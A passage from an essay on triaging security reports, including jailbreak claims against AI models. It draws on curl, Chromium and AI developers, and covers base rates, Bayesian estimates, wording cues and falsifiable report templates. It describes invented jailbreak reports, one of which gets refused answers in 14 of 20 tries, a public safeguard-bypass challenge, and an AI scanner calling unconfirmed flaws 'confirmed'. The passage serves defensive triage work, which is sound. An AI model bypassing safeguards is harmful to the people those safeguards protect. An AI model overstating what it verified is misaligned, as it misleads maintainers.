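Language models had made plausible reports easy to write, and curl was paying for true ones, but this can't fully explain the fall. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the others' report volumes had mostly stayed flat or dipped while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that money explains much of the problem, but he leaves open why curl fared worse than other projects that also paid.

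When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports in March 2026, Stenberg replied, as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the project had just dropped its rewards and changed platforms twice, which may have driven away some people who were guessing. Losing them would not have increased the number of true reports, though better tools could have, because they can build the software, run it and produce a working demonstration of the flaw. Stenberg says such a demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. However, Directus's published rate fell during the same months, so better tools have not improved every queue.

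Two reversals in such a short time cause problems for any rule that a team learned from old cases. Suppose a full check costs $1,000 and *V* is $10,000, so the threshold is 10%. Each January, the team uses the previous year's rate to decide whether to check reports that year. With curl's figures, it would check every report in 2025, when each check was worth at most $500, and lose at least $500 per report. It would then close every report unchecked in 2026, when each check was worth about $1,500, and miss a net gain of about $500 per report.

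The second mistake is also harder to discover. A team that closes reports without checking them will record them as false, and its statistics will appear to justify the policy. It can avoid this by fully checking a small random sample of the reports it would otherwise close.

Rules based on a surface cue, a feature visible without testing the claim, can go out of date in the same way. In 2025 a maintainer could have saved a lot of time by closing any report that seemed AI-written. By October 2026, Stenberg says, curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and all of them involved AI to some extent. A cue that appears in every report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a rule based on it would have closed the whole queue, including the true reports.

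### Choosing what to compare a report with

Any report belongs to many groups at once, and the groups have different rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Suppose an AI developer has fully checked 2,000 reports of all kinds and found 300 to be true. Of those 2,000, 300 were about jailbreaks, and 15 of these were true. Forty of the jailbreak reports claimed that the technique was universal, and none of them was. Now another claim of a universal jailbreak arrives. Its base rate is 15%, 5% or zero, depending on whether the team compares it with all reports, with jailbreak reports or with universal claims. (These numbers are invented.)

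All three figures are calculated correctly. The broad group has plenty of cases, but most are about something else, such as leaks of account data. The narrow group is more like the new report but contains only 40 cases. Narrowing it further, to universal claims from academics about this year's model, would soon leave no cases.

The choice matters in practice too, as curl's experience with different sources suggests. The code and the people judging it stayed much the same, but the results varied:

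- Two partners with AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, sent a combined 809 possible issues. About 15% were problems that curl went on to fix, according to the *Daniel's week* letter of 17 October 2025, which is a looser test than being a vulnerability.
- An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in June 2026, and produced a list of 22 issues. By the letter of 12 June 2026, curl was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.
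- A scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, a word that Stenberg, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, found a little amusing when it was the AI doing the confirming. He later wrote that the scan had found a single problem, of low severity.

Who sends a report also affects how likely it is to be true. By October 2024, curl had paid 27 people for 69 vulnerabilities, and Harry Sintonen had found 25 of them, so a report from him deserved a higher *p* than one from a stranger. The channel a report came through mattered too. According to the *Daniel's week* letter of 20 December 2025, curl confirmed none of the twelve submissions it received through HackerOne in one week that month, while good reports were coming in by email.

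A team should at least not let a reporter's wording decide a report's group. If it sorts by the word "universal", it will put Report A, which claims to work on every model, with the universal claims, and Report B with the ordinary jailbreaks because its writer described the finding modestly. Sorting by what an attacker could do if the report were true would put Report B in the right group. It would also let the team compare a new claim with old tickets that described the same ability in different words.

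### Estimating a rate from a handful of cases

The invented developer has seen 40 universal claims and confirmed none, but 40 cases are too few to show that the rate is zero. If one such claim in 60 were true, a run of 40 with no true ones would still happen about half the time. If the developer takes the rate to be zero, *pV* is also zero, and no future claim of this kind will be worth checking, whatever the stakes.

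A standard remedy is to start with a rough estimate from a broader group and let the narrow group adjust it. Statisticians often express the starting estimate as a beta distribution, which spreads probability over all the possible rates from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and the team can think of them as *a* true reports and *b* false ones that it imagines having already seen. The estimated rate is the distribution's average, *a*/(*a* + *b*). After the team checks *n* real reports and confirms *k* of them, Bayes' rule gives a new beta distribution with the average

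(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Jailbreak reports in the example were true 5% of the time, so the team might begin with *a* = 1 and *b* = 19, written Beta(1, 19). This has an average of 1 in 20 and carries the weight of 20 imagined cases. Adding 0 confirmed out of 40 gives

(1 + 0) / (1 + 19 + 40) = 1/60, or about 1.7%

The new distribution is Beta(1, 59), which has a mean of 1.7%. There is about a 95% chance that the true rate is below 5%, and about a 26% chance that it is below 0.5%. Despite this uncertainty, with *V* at $500,000, a check is worth about $8,300 on average, more than twice the $3,600 cost of three days' work. If the next universal claim proved true, the estimate would roughly double to 2 in 61, or 3.3%.

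With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. A team that began by treating every rate as equally likely, or Beta(1, 1), would estimate 1 in 42, or 2.4%. A team that began by expecting one true report in a thousand, or Beta(1, 999), would estimate about 0.1% and would not run the three-day check. The 40 cases are too few to show which team is right, but writing down *a* and *b* at least lets colleagues see the assumption and debate it.

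Weekly figures from curl show how the method steadies an estimate. In the December week, curl confirmed none of twelve reports, a raw rate of zero. In the first week of August 2026, after a month in which it had accepted no reports, it confirmed one of seven, a raw rate of 14%, according to the *Daniel's week* letter of 8 August 2026. Starting from Beta(1, 19) each time gives estimates of 3.1% and 7.4%. The first fits Stenberg's figure for 2025. The second looks too low for 2026, when the rate was probably closer to 15%, because the 5% starting point comes from 2025. A team therefore also has to keep its starting estimate up to date.

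The formula also assumes that someone properly checked all 40 reports. If the team closed 30 of them after a glance, only the other ten count, and the estimate should be 1 in 30, or 3.3%.

### Extraordinary claims about AI

No AI developer appears to have published the share of extraordinary claims that proved true. The nearest evidence is a public challenge Anthropic ran in February 2025, which invited people to get past the safeguards on one of its models. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams won money, or about one team for every 85 participants and every 75,000 chats.

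Neither figure is a base rate for triage, because the challenge counted people and chats, while a safety team receives claims. The participants also had a fixed target and a fixed test of success, and Anthropic decided who had passed. If an attack failed, they could try another without reporting it. A stranger who writes to a general inbox can pick the target and the test, and may send a claim after a single surprising chat. The stranger may also have stumbled on something that nobody set as a task, so the challenge could understate the chance of some kinds of discovery.

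The result is also old, and Anthropic has had plenty of time to change the safeguards involved. It does rule out a starting estimate of zero, since several teams succeeded where most people who tried failed. To find an actual rate, a developer will have to log the extraordinary claims it receives and how thoroughly it checked each one.

Claims that an AI has made a startling discovery need a fresh estimate too. In 2026 AI produced an attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, and another on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. A triager who had learned from earlier cases that chatbots don't find real attacks on cryptography would have been wrong about both. But neither result makes it likely that a chatbot has shown someone how to break the encryption behind online banking. Cryptographers attack weakened ciphers to learn how much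 safety margin the full version has, and an attack that works on a weakened version may not work on the full one. The two attacks are a good reason to raise *p* for reports of similar results, but a much weaker reason to raise it for claims to have broken everything.

Before September 2026, curl had gone almost three years without a vulnerability graded high. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to report a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. According to Stenberg, the team confirmed it within hours and graded it high rather than critical only because a successful attack would be extremely difficult. Seven weeks later, the same scanning service sent the batch of 45 claims, in which the maintainers found nothing above low severity.

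## What the wording of a report reveals

Before opening a report, a triager can use the base rate to estimate how likely the claim is to be valid. The next evidence is the report's text. Reading it takes minutes, so even a weak cue in the wording would be useful if the team knew how much it should change that estimate.

### Counting jargon

Many people believe they can recognise a nonsense report by its jargon, and one way to test this is to count. Jargon density is the number of different specialist or newly coined terms per 100 words. A second count covers only undefined terms, meaning those that neither the report nor any standard reference explains. This invented passage is in the style of Report A:

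> The Sovereign Key opens the consent lattice through recursive phase alignment. Once the lattice is open, the model's refusal field collapses and its obedience kernel binds to the speaker. This survives retraining, because every transformer inherits the same root harmonic.

It has eight terms in 40 words, a jargon density of 20 terms per 100 words. Engineers use two of them every day, "retraining" and "transformer" (the design behind most language models). The other six (Sovereign Key, consent lattice, recursive phase alignment, refusal field, obedience kernel and root harmonic) are undefined, so it has 15 undefined terms per 100 words.

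An expert might describe a crash like this:

> A malformed frame makes the parser free its header buffer twice. AddressSanitizer reports a double free on the second call, and the attached stack trace shows the path. The fuzzer's saved input reproduces the crash on the current release build.

Like the first passage, this one is invented and has 40 words and eight jargon terms: frame, parser, header buffer, AddressSanitizer (a tool that detects memory errors), double free, stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to a crash), fuzzer (a program that feeds software many odd inputs) and release build. Its jargon density is also 20, but its undefined count is zero because a programmer could look up every term. A filter based on jargon density alone would treat the two passages alike.

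Undefined terms matter more because they make a claim impossible to test. If a report says that an "obedience kernel" has "bound to a speaker", an engineer can't check this until the reporter explains what the engineer would see if it were true. New kinds of flaw need names, as "prompt injection" once did, so a coined term with a clear definition is not included in the count of undefined terms.

Both counts include each term only once, so they fall as a text gets longer and repeats itself. Report A's thirty-odd coinages over eleven pages probably come to less than one per 100 words. To compare reports fairly, a team should count over the same length of text in each, such as the first 200 words.

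### What the checklists look for

Scientists who receive many revolutionary theories in the post have long kept lists of warning signs. *The Crackpot Index* (Baez, 1998) is a scoring sheet for physics theories that starts each one at minus 5 points. A word in capitals adds 5, comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40, and claiming a revolutionary theory without giving concrete testable predictions adds 50. Each new term without a proper definition adds 10, so Report A would score about 300 from undefined terms alone.

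The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) because he wanted to decide in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) addresses people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, and lists features that their situations tend to share. *Shepherding AI Reports* is closest to the work of a safety team. It is a guide for the people who sort security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser.

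The items on all four lists mix matters of style with facts that a triager can check:

| Checklist | Style | Checkable fact |
|---|---|---|
| Baez | Words in capitals; comparisons to Einstein or Galileo; talk of a "paradigm shift" | New terms without definitions; no testable predictions |
| Aaronson | No use of TeX, the usual typesetting system in mathematics; poetic passages on deep implications | Conflict with a known impossibility result; a conclusion that claims less than the abstract |
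| eggsyntax | Words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "coherence"; a chatbot's praise for the writer | Confirmation that comes from a chatbot |
| Chromium | Emojis; long passages on potential impact | Functions, files or sections of a standard that don't exist; impossible stack traces; a proof of concept with no code |

Aaronson's tenth sign, that the techniques seem too weak for the problem, fits neither column. He calls it the hardest sign to apply but often the decisive one. He compares it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then being told you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but you never crossed an ocean. Report A fails this test. For a typed phrase to give lasting control of every model, it would have to change something on the servers of many separate companies, and the report describes no step that could do this.

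None of the lists comes with error rates. Aaronson comes closest, estimating that the TeX test catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. A likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often correct papers fail it, and he mentions only that David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing, wrote breakthrough papers without TeX. He also warns that a correct paper can fail some of the tests and a wrong one can pass all ten.

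Chromium's guide tells triagers to use its signs to judge whether AI wrote a report, and to give such reports lower priority than ones that look human-written and high-quality. This helps little on a team like curl's, where every recent report involves AI. The guide's next steps are sound whoever wrote the report. Triagers are told to skip the prose and go to the code, look up any CVE numbers, read the proof of concept without running it yet, and search the source code to see whether the stack trace is plausible. If a report has neither a simple proof of concept that looks workable nor a plausible stack trace, the guide advises against a detailed analysis.

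Reports about a model's behaviour rarely include a stack trace, but they contain other details to check. Report B gives a model version, a date and a number of conversations. The company can look up whether it offered that version on 3 March and, if its privacy rules allow, whether the writer's account opened 20 conversations that day.

### A fabricated report, item by item

In May 2025, curl received a report of a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts how Stenberg critiqued the report in a conference talk. The report looked legitimate because it named the curl version, described how to set up a test environment, and included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs.

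The function blamed in the report did not exist in curl. According to Stenberg's slides, the crash, the debugger session and the processor register values shown in it were also made up. He told his audience that he was a little inexperienced then and wasted far too much time on the report.

A fabricated report needs detail to look credible, but a triager can look up every detail. The most useful one to check is the one the claim depends on. In this case, the supposed flaw was in a function that wasn't in the source code, which a search for its name would have shown in seconds. Without the function, there was nothing left to investigate. If only a reference to some older flaw had been wrong, the bug itself could still have been real. Honest reporters also misspell names or work from an old version, so when the stakes are high, it is worth asking about a missing function before closing the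 report.

Reports that pass such checks can still be wrong, because looking up names doesn't show whether a reported vulnerability is just a harmless bug.

### How well wording predicts truth

Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint server arXiv, discovered by accident that software could pick out fringe science by its vocabulary. Reyes-Galindo interviewed him about it for *Automating the Horae* (2016). Ginsparg had built a classifier that sorted papers into subjects by their technical words, and the papers it occasionally couldn't place often turned out to be fringe work. Unusual papers also stood out in a second filter, which used only the most common words in the language, words that carry almost no content. His explanation is that people who train in a field learn to write in a very specific way, which outsiders don't reproduce.

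These interviews supply no error rates, so they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. The server also used its filters cautiously. According to *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), the software flags doubtful submissions and holds them for a person to review. Reyes-Galindo cites an analysis showing that moderators rejected slightly under 1% of physics papers outright in the year to June 2015. If Ginsparg is right, the filters detect a lack of professional training. In theoretical physics, people without that training are usually wrong. Jailbreaking has no comparable training, so unusual prose may be much weaker evidence of whether a jailbreak works.

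Markowitz and Hancock (2016), in *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science*, measured error rates. They took 253 papers, mostly biomedical, that journals had retracted for fraudulent data, and matched each with an unretracted paper, usually from the same journal and year. They scored every paper on an index of obscure writing that rose with jargon, abstraction and causal words, and fell with readability and positive emotion words. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a dictionary of common English, so the name of a real tool such as "AddressSanitizer" would count the same as an invented word.

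The fraudulent papers averaged 1.17 on the index and the others −0.46, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. The difference is real but too small to help much in judging a single paper. When Markowitz and Hancock used the five features to classify papers, they caught 153 of the 253 fraudulent ones (60.5%) but also flagged 117 of the 253 genuine ones (46%). Overall accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

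Genuine papers were flagged about 0.76 times as often as fraudulent ones. If the same ratio held for vulnerability reports with a base rate of 15%, a flag would lower the probability that a report is true to about 12%, and the absence of a flag would raise it to about 19%, which would change few decisions. The ratio may not apply to vulnerability reports, since the fraudulent papers came from scientists who knew what a genuine paper looks like, whereas many people who send in false vulnerability reports sincerely believe them.

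A much larger study, *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers 120,918 bug reports made to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, including 3,000 in which the researchers identified AI involvement. About 51% of the AI-involved reports reached the top grade for completeness, compared with 34% of the rest, and part of the gap remained when the researchers compared reports from the same project and quarter. However, maintainers were no more likely to confirm the AI-involved reports than the others.

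The researchers then modelled the 68,773 reports that had a clear verdict. Their results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a report is valid when it has some feature with the odds when it doesn't. Using AI to write the report made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.41). Using AI to reproduce and test the problem was associated with higher odds that the report was valid (odds ratio 2.25, 1.16 to 4.38).

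Omissions were also informative. The odds ratio was 0.67 when a report didn't identify the affected component, 0.79 when it didn't give the conditions that trigger the problem, and 0.83 when it lacked steps to reproduce it. A missing summary made no difference.

An odds ratio equals the likelihood ratio for having a feature divided by the likelihood ratio for lacking it, so reading it as a likelihood ratio can make the feature look like stronger evidence than it is. When the feature is rare, the odds ratio is close to the likelihood ratio for having it. Fewer than 8% of reports failed to identify the component, so a triager could treat the odds ratio of 0.67 as a rough likelihood ratio for that omission. It would lower a 15% base rate to about 11%.

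Most of the reports in this study describe ordinary bugs on public trackers, and the results may differ for claims of disaster. Two language models labelled the reports, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. Just over half of the AI-involved reports from 2026 had no clear verdict, so the final pattern could change. Liu and colleagues also found that maintainers rejected 8 of 34 explicitly AI-generated demonstrations (24%), compared with 5% of other demonstrations. An attached proof of concept is also a surface cue until somebody runs it.

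### Why style is losing its value

A style cue works only while true and false reports come from people who write differently. As both groups adopt the same language models, their prose converges and the cue's likelihood ratio moves towards 1. The models also make false reports more convincing. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites work by Kabir and colleagues showing that readers preferred AI-generated explanations for their clarity and structure even when the explanations were incorrect. The survey also describes people feeding unreliable scanner alerts to a model, which turns them into reports that look rigorous.

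People also use the same models to rewrite true reports, so length is now a common feature of real reports as well as invented ones. In his talk in early 2026, Stenberg listed his signs of an AI-written report: excessive politeness, perfect English, titles with every main word capitalised, bullet points in threes and too much length. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026) reports that by October, eight months later, he was saying that accurate AI-assisted reports were often hundreds of lines long, convoluted and repetitive.

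A cue to quality can even reverse when a language model helps with the writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which papers were written with a model's help, measured how complex the writing was, and checked which of the preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a model's help, but a lower chance among those written with it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

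Markowitz and Hancock found that fraudulent papers were harder to read than genuine ones. Kusumegi and colleagues, using the same readability formula, found that harder human-written papers were more likely to be published. Both can be true, because the first study looked at fraud and the second at publication. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, and the second study used old models and a method for detecting AI help that misses people who edit its output heavily. A triager who sees a difficult paragraph can't tell from either study whether it makes the claim more or less likely to be true.

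Signs of AI help are becoming too common to help much in telling true reports from false ones. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) states its main finding in its title. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that such help is not simply a marker of lower quality. If at least half of true reports carry a cue, seeing it can at most halve the odds that a report is true, even if every false report carries it too.

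Checking a report's factual claims, such as whether a function it names exists, remains useful however well the report is written. Better tools can stop reporters from inventing functions, so the check will catch fewer false reports, but a report that fails it is as suspect as before.

### Screening for invented references

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. To check facts on a large scale, it used software that extracted the references from a submission and looked for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web (ICLR, 2026). Many papers cited works that don't exist, a familiar error of language models.

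The software also flagged real works, with what the organisers call a "significant false positive rate". Their example is a paper whose non-English title the submission's authors had translated into English. Because of these errors, area chairs, who are senior reviewers, looked at each flagged paper first, and then the programme chairs checked all of them by hand, so at least three people examined each one. ICLR rejected the confirmed cases without further review and let authors appeal. ICLR (2025) had similarly announced that area chairs would check flags from software that detects AI-written text, because the detectors could be wrong.

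Small error rates add up across many facts. If a checker wrongly flags one real reference in 100, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of honest papers that have 50 references. A vulnerability report with dozens of file names and version numbers has the same problem, which is another reason to check the few facts the claim depends on.

An invented reference also doesn't show that the rest of a paper is false. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 300 ICLR submissions and reported confirmed invented references in 50, some of which had average review scores of 8 out of 10. The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found non-existent citations in over 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected them after experts confirmed the problem. Both conferences treat invented references as a breach of ethics, which is a fair rule for deciding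 what to publish. But a safety team has to find out whether the flaw is real, because an attacker could exploit a real flaw even if the report cites a source that doesn't exist.

### Whom the cues penalise

Judging reports by their style most disadvantages people who learned the field, or the language, somewhere unusual. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that a paper's pattern of common words varies mainly with its subject and the author's native language. A filter for unusual word patterns will therefore tend to flag some second-language writers along with fringe ones.

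Markowitz and Hancock found no sign that the gap between fraudulent and genuine papers differed between continents, and concluded that location didn't explain the gap. But about 31% of the fraudulent papers had a first author based in Asia, compared with 17% of the matched papers, so a general difference in style between continents could still account for part of it.

Language models can help such writers, but using one can also count against them. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that adopting a model was associated with a 43% to 89% rise in output for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, depending on the preprint server, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Yet Stenberg's list counts perfect English as a sign of AI. A researcher in Hanoi whose own English might make her look like an outsider could be taken for a bot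 if she has a model correct it.

When prose stops being informative, readers may turn to reputation. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions, which would cancel out much of what the models have done for outsiders. Reputation is informative, as Sintonen's record at curl shows, but a newcomer has no record. One physicist whom Reyes-Galindo interviewed had used unfashionable mathematics for some 35 years and had posted papers in a prestigious arXiv category. He had left academic life by the time arXiv finally accepted a later paper, which had already been published in a conference volume. arXiv put it in "general physics", a category that many physicists regard as a bin for crackpots.

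### Measuring a cue on closed reports

A team can measure how well a cue works on its own past reports. It needs reports that somebody fully checked, and people to mark which cues each report contains without knowing how it turned out. Take again the invented developer with 2,000 checked reports, of which 300 were true. Its staff might find this:

| Cue | True reports with the cue (of 300) | False reports with the cue (of 1,700) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a report with the cue is true |
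|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 30 (10%) | 204 (12%) | 0.83 | 13% |
| An undefined coined term | 12 (4%) | 340 (20%) | 0.20 | 3.4% |
| A central function, file or model version that doesn't exist | 3 (1%) | 425 (25%) | 0.04 | 0.7% |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. The last column applies it to the base rate of 15%. Emojis provide almost no evidence here, but a reference to a non-existent function is strong evidence. Whether that evidence justifies closing a report unchecked depends on the threshold *c*/*V*. If a check costs $150 and the flaw would cost $10,000, the threshold is 1.5%, and the team can close reports that name something non-existent. If the flaw would cost $500,000, the threshold is 0.03%, and none of the three cues justifies closing a report unchecked.

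Small counts make these ratios uncertain. Only 12 true reports contained an undefined term, so the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.11 to 0.35. Cues also overlap, so multiplying their ratios would count some of the same evidence twice. For example, someone who invents terms may be more likely to use emojis. Measuring the combination directly is safer if enough reports contain both cues.

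Safety teams should also compare reports of the same kind. If most false reports are about jailbreaks and most true ones are about leaks of account data, the word "jailbreak" will look like a sign of falsehood. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* controls for details such as an article's keywords, which helps separate style from topic. A safety team can do the same by calculating a separate ratio for each type of flaw.

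Past decisions can bias the data. Reyes-Galindo notes that arXiv updated its filters based partly on moderators' decisions, but the moderators could see the subject classifier's results, so the filters helped produce the evidence that supported them. A team should therefore exclude any report that was closed because of the cue it is now measuring. It should also repeat the measurement on new reports every few months, because the significance of a report's length changed quickly at curl.

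Finally, the team can check whose true reports a rule would dismiss. Suppose 60 of the 300 true reports came from first-time reporters, including 9 of the 12 with an undefined term. Closing every report with an undefined term would dismiss 15% of the newcomers' true reports but just over 1% of everyone else's. Asking the reporter to define the term takes a minute and would save most of those reports if the newcomers reply.

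## Turning a claim into something that could fail

A reporter can define every term and still make a claim that no test could count against. Suppose Report A's writer defines the "consent lattice" as whatever makes a model obey, and says that the Sovereign Key opens it. If the model obeys after someone types the key, the writer can say the lattice opened, and if it refuses, that the lattice stayed shut. Trying the key would not test the claim, because the claim fits both results.

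Philosophers have argued for about a century over what is wrong with claims like this. The debate is called the demarcation problem because it began as a search for the line between science and pseudoscience.

### Popper and his critics

Karl Popper, the philosopher who started the modern debate, traced his interest in it to 1919. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, although he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behaviour. For example, if one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save it, Adler could say that both needed to prove their daring to themselves.

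Einstein's theory of gravitation was different because it could have failed. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the photographs from the 1919 eclipse had shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory has to rule out some results, a requirement he called falsifiability, and that a successful prediction supports a theory only if people would have expected a different result without it.

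Critics replied that scientists often keep theories that the facts contradict. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, denies any sharp line between a puzzle, which researchers expect to solve within their theory, and an observation that counts against the theory itself. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, points out that when Newton published his theory of gravity, everyone knew it could not properly explain the moon's motion. Lakatos judged whole research programmes by whether they predicted surprising new facts, as Newton's did when Halley used it to forecast a comet's return 72 years ahead. He thought a new programme might need decades to make such predictions.

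This objection has less force in triage, because most vulnerability claims are much smaller than a research programme. Lakatos accepts that one black swan can refute "all swans are white", and denies only that such simple trial and error amounts to science. The claim that a certain phrase unlocks a certain model is about as simple as the swan claim.

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that the search for a line between science and non-science had failed. He thought the activities people call scientific are too varied for any set of conditions to fit all of them and nothing else. He wanted to drop the word "pseudoscience", which he said did "only emotive work". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, interest in the problem seems to have waned after that but has since revived.

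Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, agrees with Laudan that no such set of conditions exists but doesn't think anyone needs one. People use the word "game" without trouble, although no single feature is common to all games. He proposes judging fields by their degree of empirical support and theoretical soundness, and astrology does badly on both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson thinks a definition is possible if each discipline adds its own criteria. Maarten Boudry thinks it matters a great deal how to tell real science from imitations, but little where science ends and philosophy or everyday reasoning begins.

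A safety team can test a claim without classifying the field or the person it came from. Pigliucci, for example, calls creationism a pseudoscience, yet says that anyone can easily test its claim that the earth is a few thousand years old. Popper also noted that pseudoscience "may happen to stumble on the truth". A triager can therefore leave open whether Report A's writer is a crank, and ask what typing the key would make a model do that it would not otherwise have done.

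### "Some prompt" and "this prompt"

Whether a test can prove or refute a claim depends partly on words such as "some" and "always". "Some phrase makes this model obey any order" is an existence claim. One working phrase would prove it, but no search could refute it, because an untried phrase might still work. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper explains that a pure existence claim rules nothing out. Elsewhere he gives the example of a theory that some sequence of Latin couplets, recited in the right way at the right time and place, will make the Devil appear. No number of failed recitations could show that this theory is false.

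The reporter therefore has to supply the phrase, which takes a minute for anyone who has seen it work. A team that had to look for it could search indefinitely. Without the phrase, *c* has no upper limit, so the report's ranking score, *pV*/*c*, falls towards zero however high the stakes.

A single failure refutes a universal claim such as "This phrase always makes the model obey", but no number of successes can prove it, since the next try might fail. Many true reports instead claim that an attack works some fraction of the time, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. It takes repeated tries to support or undermine these claims.

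| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some phrase unlocks the model | One phrase that works | Nothing |
| This phrase always unlocks the model | Nothing | One failure |
| This phrase unlocks the model in about 70% of tries | No single try; many tries can support it | No single try; many tries can count against it |

A failed test counts against a claim only if the tester followed the steps on the right version of the model. Popper thought that overturning a theory required an effect others could reproduce, not just a few stray observations. A second person should repeat the test before a team closes a serious report because of one failed attempt.

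A reporter can make an existence claim testable by limiting the search. If she says that one of the 50 phrases in an attached file works every time, the team can refute the claim by seeing each phrase fail once.

Many extraordinary claims shift between the "some" and "always" versions. A reporter gets one alarming answer from a chatbot and writes that his prompt defeats every safeguard. The answer proves only that the prompt worked once. A triager tries the prompt on ten other questions, and the model refuses them all. The reporter replies that the wording needs adjusting to each question, so he is now claiming only that some wording works for each one. No test can refute that claim, yet he still has "every safeguard" in the subject line of his report.

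The team needs to know exactly which claim it is testing. If a triager takes *p* from the modest claim and *V* from the sweeping one, the resulting *pV* is not a valid estimate for either.

### Chromium's required sentence

Chromium makes reporters write that sentence themselves. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that look for bugs in the browser, requires every security report to take this form:

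> An attacker can cause Chromium to [harm] by [steps].

According to the guide, someone who cannot clearly describe both the harm to the user and the steps that cause it does not have a security bug report. In one of its examples, an attacker gets the browser to reveal a cookie from another website by loading that site inside a page with a certain setting. A cookie is a small file that a site stores in the browser, often to keep a user logged in.

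The guide also lists the effects that count as proof. A proof of concept must have a result that other people can observe, and what counts depends on the kind of flaw:

- For a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a protected part of the browser, the demonstration can make that part crash with a memory error of a listed type, or make it run code that the attacker supplied.
- For a flaw that breaks the separation between websites, one site must read private text or a cookie belonging to another, or run its own script there.
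- For a flaw involving browser extensions, an extension must do something that it should not be able to do.

Log messages don't count, because they can be misleading. A separate list covers things that Chromium never treats as security bugs, however easy they are to trigger, such as attacks that need physical access to the computer. Like Hansson's proposal, this arrangement has one general requirement and extra criteria for each kind of flaw.

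Chromium's *Security Shepherd*, its manual for triaging vulnerability reports, puts the burden of proof mainly on the reporter. Triagers look for the evidence before they try to understand or reproduce the problem. If the evidence is missing, they close the report and say what it lacks, and the reporter can file again. Showing "weird behavior", such as strange values or scary messages on the screen, isn't enough.

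The manual also tells triagers to close any report that is "not probably valid". Read literally, this sets a 50% threshold, far above the *c*/*V* of a serious flaw. But Chromium receives hundreds of reports a week, and closing one is much like asking for more evidence, since the reporter can come back. The rule does the most harm when a reporter with a real flaw gives up. For an extraordinary claim, a team could keep the same standard of evidence but leave the report open for a week or two while waiting for an answer.

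### A version for AI systems

Chromium's sentence needs some changes before it will work for AI. The list of things that are never security bugs includes using a crafted prompt to make the browser's AI features produce harmful or misleading output, so the guide has no standard of proof for jailbreaks. AI systems also vary more than browsers do. A company may change a model without telling its users, and the same prompt may work on one try and fail on the next. A longer version of the sentence could read:

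> An attacker with [access] can cause [model and version] to [observable effect] by [steps], in [number] of [number] tries. The claim is wrong if [result].

Report B already fills in most of this:

| Field | What the reporter should state | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, the product or interface, and the date | In its first file; developer interface, 3 March |
| Attacker's access | What the attacker needs beforehand, such as an account or a victim who opens a web page | An account for the developer interface |
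| Steps | Everything a stranger would have to do, in order | Paste the attached paragraph in front of a question, in a new conversation |
| Observable effect | Something that others can see and that would not happen without the attack | Full answers to questions the model normally refuses |
| Success rate | Successes and total tries, including failures | 14 of 20 |
| Refuting result | What would make the reporter withdraw the claim | Not given |

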